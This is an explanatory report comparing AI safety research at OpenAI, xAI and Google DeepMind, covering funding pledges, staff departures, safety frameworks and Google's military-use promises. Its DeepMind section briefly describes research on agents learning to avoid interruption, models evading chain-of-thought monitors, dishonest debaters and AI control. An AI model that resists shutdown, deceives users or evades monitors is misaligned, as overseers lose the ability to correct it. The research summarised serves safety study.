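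- Paul Christiano looked for a middle way between having a person approve every decision, which grows expensive as systems improve, and leaving a system to pursue a goal unsupervised. The system would do what a human operator would have done. It would have to predict the operator correctly, and the operator would need help to check decisions too complex to follow unaided.

Another grant went to Heather Roff to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". When Musk signed the July letter, he was therefore paying for research on this concept, which the letter used as a test but did not define. The largest award listed for a centre, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

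Carrier Management (2015) quoted Tegmark as saying that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and that this was the first investment in managing it. Open Philanthropy claimed only that this was the field's first formal request for proposals. That claim is easier to defend, since one of the winners, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been working on such problems for years.

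FLI advised finalists in its grant programme that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that the tight budgets had led some strong institutions to withdraw, and thought their absence might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat scarce among the winning topics. That scarcity looks more serious now than it did in 2015, because OpenAI and xAI went on to build their systems with deep learning.

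Musk's gift closely followed the letter's advice. But it funded outside researchers for at most three years, and it is weak evidence of what he would do with his own company.

### OpenAI's founding and Musk's departure

OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, with Sutskever as research director and Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Conn (2015) reproduced the full announcement that day in *OpenAI Announced*. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and that they wanted a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They did not mention a safety team, a safety budget or any particular line of safety research.

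The word "safely" appears once, in the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) still carries the original date, but the sentence now ends at "as possible". The edit is more relevant to the history of OpenAI than to the January letter, because the deleted word limited how widely OpenAI would share AI and did not commit it to any research.

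OpenAI's backers said they had committed $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) put Musk's share at less than $45 million, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million. This money supported OpenAI as a whole, so adding it to the $10 million would overstate spending on safety.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. At the time, OpenAI attributed his departure to a possible conflict with Tesla's own work on AI (Huddleston, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*). Six years later, OpenAI added that Musk had asked for majority ownership, initial board control and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company, and had then proposed a merger with Tesla. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Musk claimed that Altman and his deputy Greg Brockman had betrayed a shared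 plan to keep OpenAI a non-profit. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, so the court never decided who was right about the plan.

Musk co-chaired OpenAI for its first 26 months, when it was small. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* dates his last contribution to four years before the suit, which suggests that he kept giving money for about two years after his time as co-chair. Sutskever stayed for almost eight and a half years and was chief scientist when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If OpenAI's safety research reflects on any signer of the January letter, it reflects mostly on Sutskever.

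### The promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) they explained that the usual way of making models behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people judging a model's output, which they will not be able to do for a system far more capable than they are. Christiano had described this difficulty in his grant proposal eight years earlier.

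Their four-year plan was to build an automated researcher, about as capable as a human one, and have it do much of the remaining work. First they needed a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to assess, using other AI systems to help with the assessment. They would then check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

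All of this is research of the kind the January letter recommended, and OpenAI pledged a specific amount of compute, the supply of specialised chips that train and run AI models: "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The pledge committed OpenAI to less than it may seem to. It covered only the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI would spread the 20 per cent "over the next four years" but did not specify how much would come in each, and it assigned the compute to the problem, not to the team. Sutskever and Leike called the team their "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

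The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its allocation came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between reviews. One of these people said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little until the last year.

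Kahn's sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing their OpenAI shares, which the company could at that time reclaim from former employees who criticised it. Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

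The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever took no part in directing the team after that month, which left it without the one member who had enough standing to argue for its share of chips.

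Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members elsewhere. The team had produced some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. OpenAI still had more than three years to keep its promise and could have done so by giving the compute to other teams, but defending the company on those grounds would require evidence that it did.

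Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They also favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Their first point is close to the fairer reading of the January letter, which is that safety research should grow as systems become more capable. Altman is not known to have signed the letter, but he accepted much the same standard for OpenAI.

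### What the promised compute would have amounted to

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have fallen quickly, because the promised amount was fixed in July 2023 while the company's total kept growing.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, measures the company's compute by the electrical power it needs. She puts it at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. If OpenAI had secured roughly 0.2 GW when it made the promise, the promised 20 per cent was about 0.04 GW. That amount would have been about 7 per cent of the total in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025. In general, if total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 per cent of the total falls to 20/*g*ᵗ per cent after *t* years.

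The second column of the table gives OpenAI's own figures. The other two are estimates. One assumes safety work kept the full 0.04 GW throughout, and the other assumes the least generous even split, a quarter of that amount in each of the four years.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Share if safety work had 0.04 GW | Share if it had 0.01 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
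| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

These shares could be wrong in two ways, neither of which changes the conclusion much. They could be too low, because "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed. If it had secured twice as much as it was running, the 2.1 per cent for 2025 would become 4.2 per cent. They could also be too high, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* allows for this and estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, 20 per cent falls to 1.25 per cent in two years.

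Many readers probably took the announcement as a promise of a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had at any given time. That would have amounted to 0.38 GW by 2025, more than nine times the actual offer, which was a large, one-off increase for a new field. OpenAI would have had to offer more for its safety research to keep up with its models after 2023.

### Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI's later safety work

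Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and became its chief executive when Gross left a year later. The founders said a safe superintelligence would be their only product and that they would work on safety and capabilities together. The company's stated purpose is closer to the January letter than any other company's. That purpose is not evidence of safety research, which is hard for outsiders to check because the company's combined approach leaves no separate safety budget to measure.

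The best recent figure for OpenAI's safety staff is about 200 people. It comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). One group builds guardrails and runs evaluations. Other groups handle preparedness for severe risks, alignment (training models to act on human values), the written rules for model behaviour, and investigations. Kolter said that other teams now do some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two teams OpenAI has closed.

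Some of those 200 do work the January letter did not ask for, such as investigations, so fewer than 200 must be doing the research it called for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still covers loss of control, which has its own risk tiers alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among the companies for assessing risks, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations.

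OpenAI's safety research has clearly grown in absolute terms. The company had nine founding staff and no safety team in December 2015, so 200 people is a large increase even if only half of them do research.

Safety research at OpenAI probably did not keep pace with spending on capabilities. OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. If its safety staff had grown as fast to reach 200, it would have had only about 21 of them in 2023. It very likely had more, because the Superalignment team alone had about 25 members when it ended, and OpenAI had created it in addition to existing teams that worked on current products. Headcount is a rough measure, since a researcher in 2026 may use far more compute than one in 2023. But the public evidence on compute is worse for OpenAI. Its one specific promise was for an amount of compute that would have shrunk to about 2 per cent of the total,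 and the team at the centre of that promise did not receive even its early share.

### xAI's aims and its safety framework

Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to an OpenAI timeline. He told the court in 2026 that the way to safety is for the builders of human-level AI to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). xAI does not meet that condition. Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* reports that it raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026 alone.

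xAI's declared purpose is to help people "better understand the universe", and it says that it takes safety and security seriously along the way. Its written policy came late and has become firmer since. xAI (2025) issued a first draft in February 2025, nearly two years after the company began. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the versions of the Grok chatbot that people were already using. xAI planned to update it within three months and took six.

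The August version, by xAI (2025), covers malicious use and loss of control and sets out thresholds and measurements that the company "may utilize" to manage them. In December xAI (2025) published a longer framework that sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds. "Abuse potential" is how easily users can get a model to ignore its restrictions, "concerning propensities" include a tendency to deceive users, and "dual-use capabilities" include skill at hacking. xAI separates these because they contribute to different risks. Better hacking skills, for example, raise the risk of a rogue AI but hardly change the risk of a bioterrorist attack.

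By June 2026, xAI had turned at least part of the earlier "may" into a commitment. xAI (2026) commits to fully assessing systemic risks from its most advanced models at least once a year, with smaller evaluations possible in between. The company launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so on the minimum schedule it could release and replace a whole generation of models between full assessments.

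Testing a model for deception or loss of control is part of the research the January letter recommended, and xAI had committed to some of it by the end of 2025. But a framework like xAI's shows what a company plans to do and gives little idea of how many people are doing it.

### Departures from xAI and the SpaceX merger

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that Musk aimed to use the deal to build data centres in space. On 10 February Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led xAI's research and safety efforts, said he was leaving. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Fortune, 2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had left, and that at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. Some of the founders had left well before the merger, so it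 cannot explain all the departures.

Musk reorganised the company the next day. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists four new areas, none of which is safety: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents. Musk told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration."

One former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org at xAI", and another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Futurism's *Safety Last* repeats both remarks. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him the previous September after he repeatedly warned that it was neglecting safety. Kim says he was about to present his concerns to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok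 Safety* (2026). These are allegations by former employees. Two are unnamed, and Kim has an interest in the outcome of his lawsuit.

Musk gave a different account. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a post in which he wrote that some people had to go in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution". According to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a page on the cryptocurrency news site MEXC that is not a strong source, he responded to the charge that he had dismantled the safety department by saying that safety is everyone's job.

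The two accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. If everyone is responsible for safety, a company may have no safety department and still test its products, and the framework of June 2026 suggests that somebody at xAI was still working on safety four months after the departures. "Zero safety" is therefore probably an exaggeration. Musk's answer is less convincing as a reply to the January letter. Every engineer can be careful, but research on how to keep a powerful system open to correction requires people with the time and training to do it, and it is easily neglected when it is part of everyone's job.

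The merger also changed what outsiders can learn about xAI. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its May filing disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks from Grok (Swift 2026, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*). But Axios notes that Musk could avoid elaborating on xAI in court because securities rules had put SpaceX in a "quiet period" before the sale.

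xAI's safety research grew in absolute terms between 2023 and 2025, if only because it started from nothing. Since February 2026 it has more likely shrunk. That judgment rests on the loss of its leader, the new structure and the former employees' accounts, since the reports give no count of safety staff before or after. xAI's spending on capabilities was meanwhile growing fast. The $20 billion round was 2,000 times Musk's gift of 2015, and there is no sign of safety research growing on anything like that scale. FLI's reviewers, for their part, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in the summer of 2026 and gave it a failing grade. On the fairer reading of the January letter, xAI in 2026 comes close to going against its advice.

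## Safety research at Google DeepMind and how it compares

In 2016, the year after its founders signed the January letter, DeepMind had its first team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. A February 2025 recruitment post from Google DeepMind gives that date and names Legg as the team's executive sponsor.

### Early work on interruption and human preferences

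Some of DeepMind's first safety papers addressed problems raised in the document attached to the letter. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They imagined a robot that gets a small reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so the robot learns to expect little reward from going out and stays indoors.

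Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, so interruptions do not distort its estimates in the long run. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what actually happened next, including interruptions, so it needs a small change. The proof holds only under idealised conditions, so it was a first step towards solving the shutdown problem.

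Another difficulty is that people often recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule that scores it. In 2017 Legg and Jan Leike, who was then at DeepMind, worked on this with colleagues including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent and picked the better one in each pair. A second program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions were used to score the agent during training. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The method developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

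Legg also helped create eight small test worlds that year, each with a reward the agent could see and a hidden score for what its designers really wanted. The team tried two standard agents, and neither could solve them satisfactorily.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Rohin Shah leads what is now the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes it as the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

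Much of the team's recent work concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anyone who reads it may catch a harmful plan. Many researchers doubted this because the written reasoning often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that the mismatch mostly occurs on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. When a task is hard enough to require written steps, those steps must contain relevant information, and the most worrying kinds of sabotage are probably that hard. The team tested this and found that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need their chain of thought.

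The argument would fail for a model that did most of its reasoning internally, so the team has developed a way to measure how far the argument still applies to a new design. The team has also published a roadmap for AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it has the wrong goals. Google's security teams have helped build monitors into AI agents that the company uses internally.

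A more theoretical line of work uses debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. A dishonest debater can win by breaking an easy problem into many hard pieces, so that its opponent cannot find the flawed one. In the team's revised version, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be true. The dishonest debater must then point to a wrong estimate, which it cannot do because it has made the pieces too obscure.

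The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate a model's internal activity into concepts people can recognise. The autoencoders mostly did badly on practical tasks, and the team moved most of that effort to other work.

All of this fits the January letter's advice. Shah and Farquhar's claims about their influence on the field are self-assessments, but most of the work is public.

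### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind also has a written procedure for severe risks. Its *Frontier safety* page dates the first version to 17 May 2024, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says this made it the third of the leading AI companies to adopt one. The company sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It tests its models against these levels and prepares safeguards in advance.

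Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google removed its weapons pledge. It set out stronger security and deployment measures and added a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say no other company's framework had at the time. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

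The outside analysis welcomes the new levels but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgment. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted both letters, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Reviewers for the index similarly complained that they could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Google says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, but the forum's independence is unclear.

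Google DeepMind told FLI that it had fully implemented version 3.1. It also said that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that its published summary for the model did not mention them.

### What Google discloses about its safety effort

The team's main published plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the plan assumes that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030. It covers both misuse by people, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that become misaligned and deceive their users. Its remedies include blocking access to dangerous capabilities and using AI to help people oversee other AI.

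Google's yearly progress report on responsible AI, published in February 2026, describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members that advises on long-term risks and opportunities. One of Google's testing teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make the company's systems misbehave. Outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, examined Gemini 3. Several pages of the report cover the benefits of Google's AI, such as flood forecasts and eye screening.

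Its account of research and testing omits how many people work on safety, what they cost and how much computing power they use. The 350 exercises are hard to interpret without these figures, since an exercise could take an afternoon or a month. They are also mostly product tests, which are only part of the work called for in the January letter.

The safety team's own publications don't include its budget or share of compute either. Shah told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the team costs "a bunch of money" that Google did not need to spend, but gave no amount.

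### Four measures of safety effort

Outsiders could judge a company's safety effort by its money, staff, computing power or papers.

Spending is the measure that best fits the January letter, because its drafters asked for an "investment". But a company's total depends heavily on what it includes. In the 2025 recruitment post, Shah was unsure whether Google had spent more on its AGI safety team than Open Philanthropy had spent on the same kind of research. That comparison left out Google's work on robustness, its governance researchers and its payments to outside testers, all of which someone else might count. A budget also doesn't show whether the money bought useful research. Even public grants can be hard to confirm. FLI credits Google DeepMind with a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year for outside researchers, but it cites a third-party directory, not Google.

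A headcount has the same problem because it depends on what counts as safety work. Shah said in August 2024 that the AGI safety teams had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was included, and excluding staff who work on the safety of current products. The teams had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. Headcounts also miss safety work spread across other departments, such as Google's work on its Frontier Safety Framework.

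The share of computing power a company gives to safety research shows what it gives up for safety, since the same chips could train a bigger model or serve customers. The best-known public figure is the 20 per cent OpenAI promised in 2023. A low share can be misleading, though, because some safety research needs few chips. According to the 2025 post, none of the team's projects was short of computing power. Shah estimated in the post that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power.

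Papers are the easiest output to count, but the count is also the easiest to misread because it treats minor and major results alike and leaves out unpublished work. Shah and Farquhar say that their team has not yet published its experimental work on debate, which takes up most of one group's time, or most of its work on safeguards. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), they expect to put a growing share of effort into building their research into Google's products, which could make Gemini safer while reducing the number of papers.

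Outsiders rely mostly on papers and staff counts because companies don't publish their budgets or chip allocations. Papers are public, but author lists, recruitment posts and occasional court testimony give only poor clues about staff numbers. FLI asked companies how many technical staff their safety teams had, and of the five that returned its survey, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named or described teams without giving their size, and the published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field, inside and outside companies, has about 620 full-time technical staff.

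### Safety papers by company

Zach Stein-Perlman started the best cross-company count of AI safety research, which he kept on the website AI Lab Watch until July 2025. FLI extended the list to 31 May 2026 and added companies he had not covered. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as work on interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations and the documents that companies release with each model.

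| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In 2023 Google DeepMind published more of these papers than the other eight companies on FLI's list combined. Its count then fell by almost a third in two years, while Anthropic's nearly tripled. Google DeepMind published seven papers in the first five months of 2026. At that rate it would publish about 17 over the full year, its highest total in the table.

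With numbers this small, a few borderline decisions could reverse a trend, and the person who decides which papers are "plausibly" helpful changed in mid-2025. The list may also miss shorter work. FLI counted 16 Google DeepMind papers from January 2025 to May 2026, whereas Shah and Farquhar mention more than two dozen papers, posts and tools over roughly two years. The periods differ and some of their items may not qualify, but the gap is large enough to matter. They also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research, which a count by company can easily leave out.

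The difference between Google DeepMind's 40 papers and OpenAI's 28 is therefore weak evidence about their relative effort. The gap between either company and xAI is much stronger evidence, since FLI would have had to overlook an entire research programme for it to be misleading.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI's index grades companies on much more than research. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

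The winter scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade for existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F |
| Microsoft | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

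FLI campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Stuart Russell, who had a leading part in both letters, is one of the seven graders. Two of the 37 indicators concern FLI itself, as they record whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. But FLI publishes its evidence, so readers can check much of the reasoning.

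The index also rewards disclosure. When OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (2025) attributed this partly to OpenAI's greater transparency, including its decision to share information for the index. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does, and that it has to take official statements as true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

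FLI's evidence sheets describe xAI's safety framework of August 2025, although xAI published a longer one that December, six months before FLI stopped collecting evidence. The graders may therefore have marked xAI down for gaps it had already filled. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, which probably hurt its score.

Small differences between scores mean little. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points between editions, which was enough to lower its grade from C+ to C. It leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points, less than one step on the grading scale. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

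The main problem with using the overall grade to judge companies against the January letter is that it mostly measures other things. Published safety research is one of four indicators in one of six areas. If the experts had weighted those four equally, it would have determined about 4 per cent of the total (1/4 × 1/6). The grade also covers privacy, whistleblower protection and, as of this edition, military use, none of which the letter asked companies to improve. The paper counts are closer to what the letter asked for.

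### Safety staff as a share of research staff

No published figure shows what fraction of Google DeepMind's research is about safety. Shah wrote in 2025 that the company did more capability research than AGI safety research, but did not know the ratio and could not easily find it. Google's July 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people, which gives an approximate size for the effort to build its main model. The table makes a rough estimate by comparing this number with Shah's figure of 30 to 50 safety staff under three assumptions.

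| Assumption | Safety staff | Research staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety teams stayed at their 2024 size | 30–50 | 3,000 | 1.0–1.7% |
| They grew by another 37 per cent | 41–69 | 3,000 | 1.4–2.3% |
| They grew, and only half the people credited were full-time researchers | 41–69 | 1,500 | 2.7–4.6% |

The true share could lie outside this range. It would be higher, perhaps much higher, if the safety count included the people who make current products safe, and lower if the total included Google DeepMind's scientists who work on subjects such as biology and had no part in Gemini.

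On the fairer reading of the January letter, growth in safety research matters more than any particular share. Shah's growth rates imply that Google DeepMind's safety teams nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024. The company has kept recruiting since then, though more slowly than Anthropic or OpenAI according to Wiblin's summary of the 2025 interview, and it has not released an updated headcount. Google DeepMind has clearly done the sustained research the letter recommended, but outsiders cannot tell whether that research has kept pace with Gemini since 2024.

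## Google's promises on military use, from the DeepMind sale in 2014 to 2025

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a year before DeepMind's founders signed the January letter. Hassabis has said that the terms of the sale ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025 and announced its new principles in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

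### The condition in the DeepMind sale

Hassabis discussed the condition in a 2015 interview with Wired. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) quotes him as ruling out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left in June 2026 in protest at a later contract.

Read literally, those words cover all work for an army, including payroll, and work for spy agencies too. Perrigo (2025), in the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, describes the promise as one about "military or weapons purposes", which leaves out intelligence work. Hassabis's version is better evidence because he negotiated the deal, but he was speaking to a journalist, and the clause itself, if there is one, may be narrower.

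The evidence that the condition had legal force is thin. In a question to Hassabis, Perrigo said that he had signed a contract barring military use, and Hassabis answered without disputing it. The only detailed account of a contract on ethics is Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the magazine 1843. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. One who knew the transaction described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted and both companies had signed in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Hodson mentions no clause on military use, so the condition could be in the sale contract, in the Review Agreement or in neither.

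Even a written clause on military use would have been hard to enforce. DeepMind could hardly have sued Google once Google owned it. The founders might have had the right to sue if they had signed in their own names, but they could also have agreed to drop the condition. Outsiders could do little to enforce a contract that neither side had published.

### What became of the ethics board

DeepMind would not say who sat on the Ethics Board or what it discussed. When a reporter asked about the board in January 2016, Hassabis replied that it had convened and was "progressing very well". One of Hodson's sources said all three founders were on the board. DeepMind declined to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement.

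The board's reported powers would have done little to restrict military work, because they applied to AGI, which did not exist. Unless the agreement contained other terms, Google could have sold an image classifier or a speech model to an army without asking the board.

DeepMind later sought more independence from Google, and Google refused. By 2021 a different board, made up mostly of senior Google staff, was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. What happened to the original board is not public. According to Turner, Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", but had then decided to work on "creating real trust" and having a say in decisions. That is a reasonable way to influence a company from inside, but it gives outsiders very little to check.

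By then, another DeepMind promise was already in doubt. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data from the company's health division would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. To Hodson, the promise seemed broken. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. The case suggests that a subsidiary has a limited ability to guarantee what its parent will do, though it did not involve weapons.

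By 2024 Google had military customers for DeepMind's technology. Perrigo names the United States and Israel among them. TechSpot reported that about 200 DeepMind employees, some 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter that year urging the company to end its contracts with armed forces. If the condition ever bound Google as Hassabis worded it, Google had stopped following it in practice before rewriting its principles in 2025. Google could argue that the condition applied to DeepMind only while it was a separate company, before Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. Hassabis did not make that argument when Perrigo asked him.

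### Project Maven

The sale condition covered only what DeepMind made, so the rest of Google could work for the Pentagon. It worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Prothom Alo's *Google won't deploy AI to build military weapons* reports that Google's software identified objects in the video. Analysts otherwise do this by eye.

More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, dates the petition to April 2018 and adds that dozens of workers resigned the following month. The petition called on Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract. Around the beginning of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It let the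 contract run out instead of canceling it, so the work ended later than the employees wanted.

Reporters and employees disagreed with Google over how close this work was to killing. In 2018 most news reports described the system as a tool for analysing video, while Fortune (2025) described Maven as a project to improve weapons targeting. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an analyst may use labelled video to count lorries or to choose which one to bomb.

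The July letter would have permitted Maven under either description, because people decided what to do about the objects the software found. The employees who protested asked for more than Hassabis and the other July signers had asked for three years earlier.

### The list of 2018 and its exceptions

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, about a week after its decision on Maven. Pichai called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. The principles had seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, followed by a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

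Under the list's four items, Google would not design or deploy AI for technologies likely to cause overall harm, for weapons, for surveillance that broke international norms, or for anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Under the first item, Google would go ahead with a technology that carried a material risk of harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The item on weapons had no such test, so it ruled them out regardless of their expected benefits.

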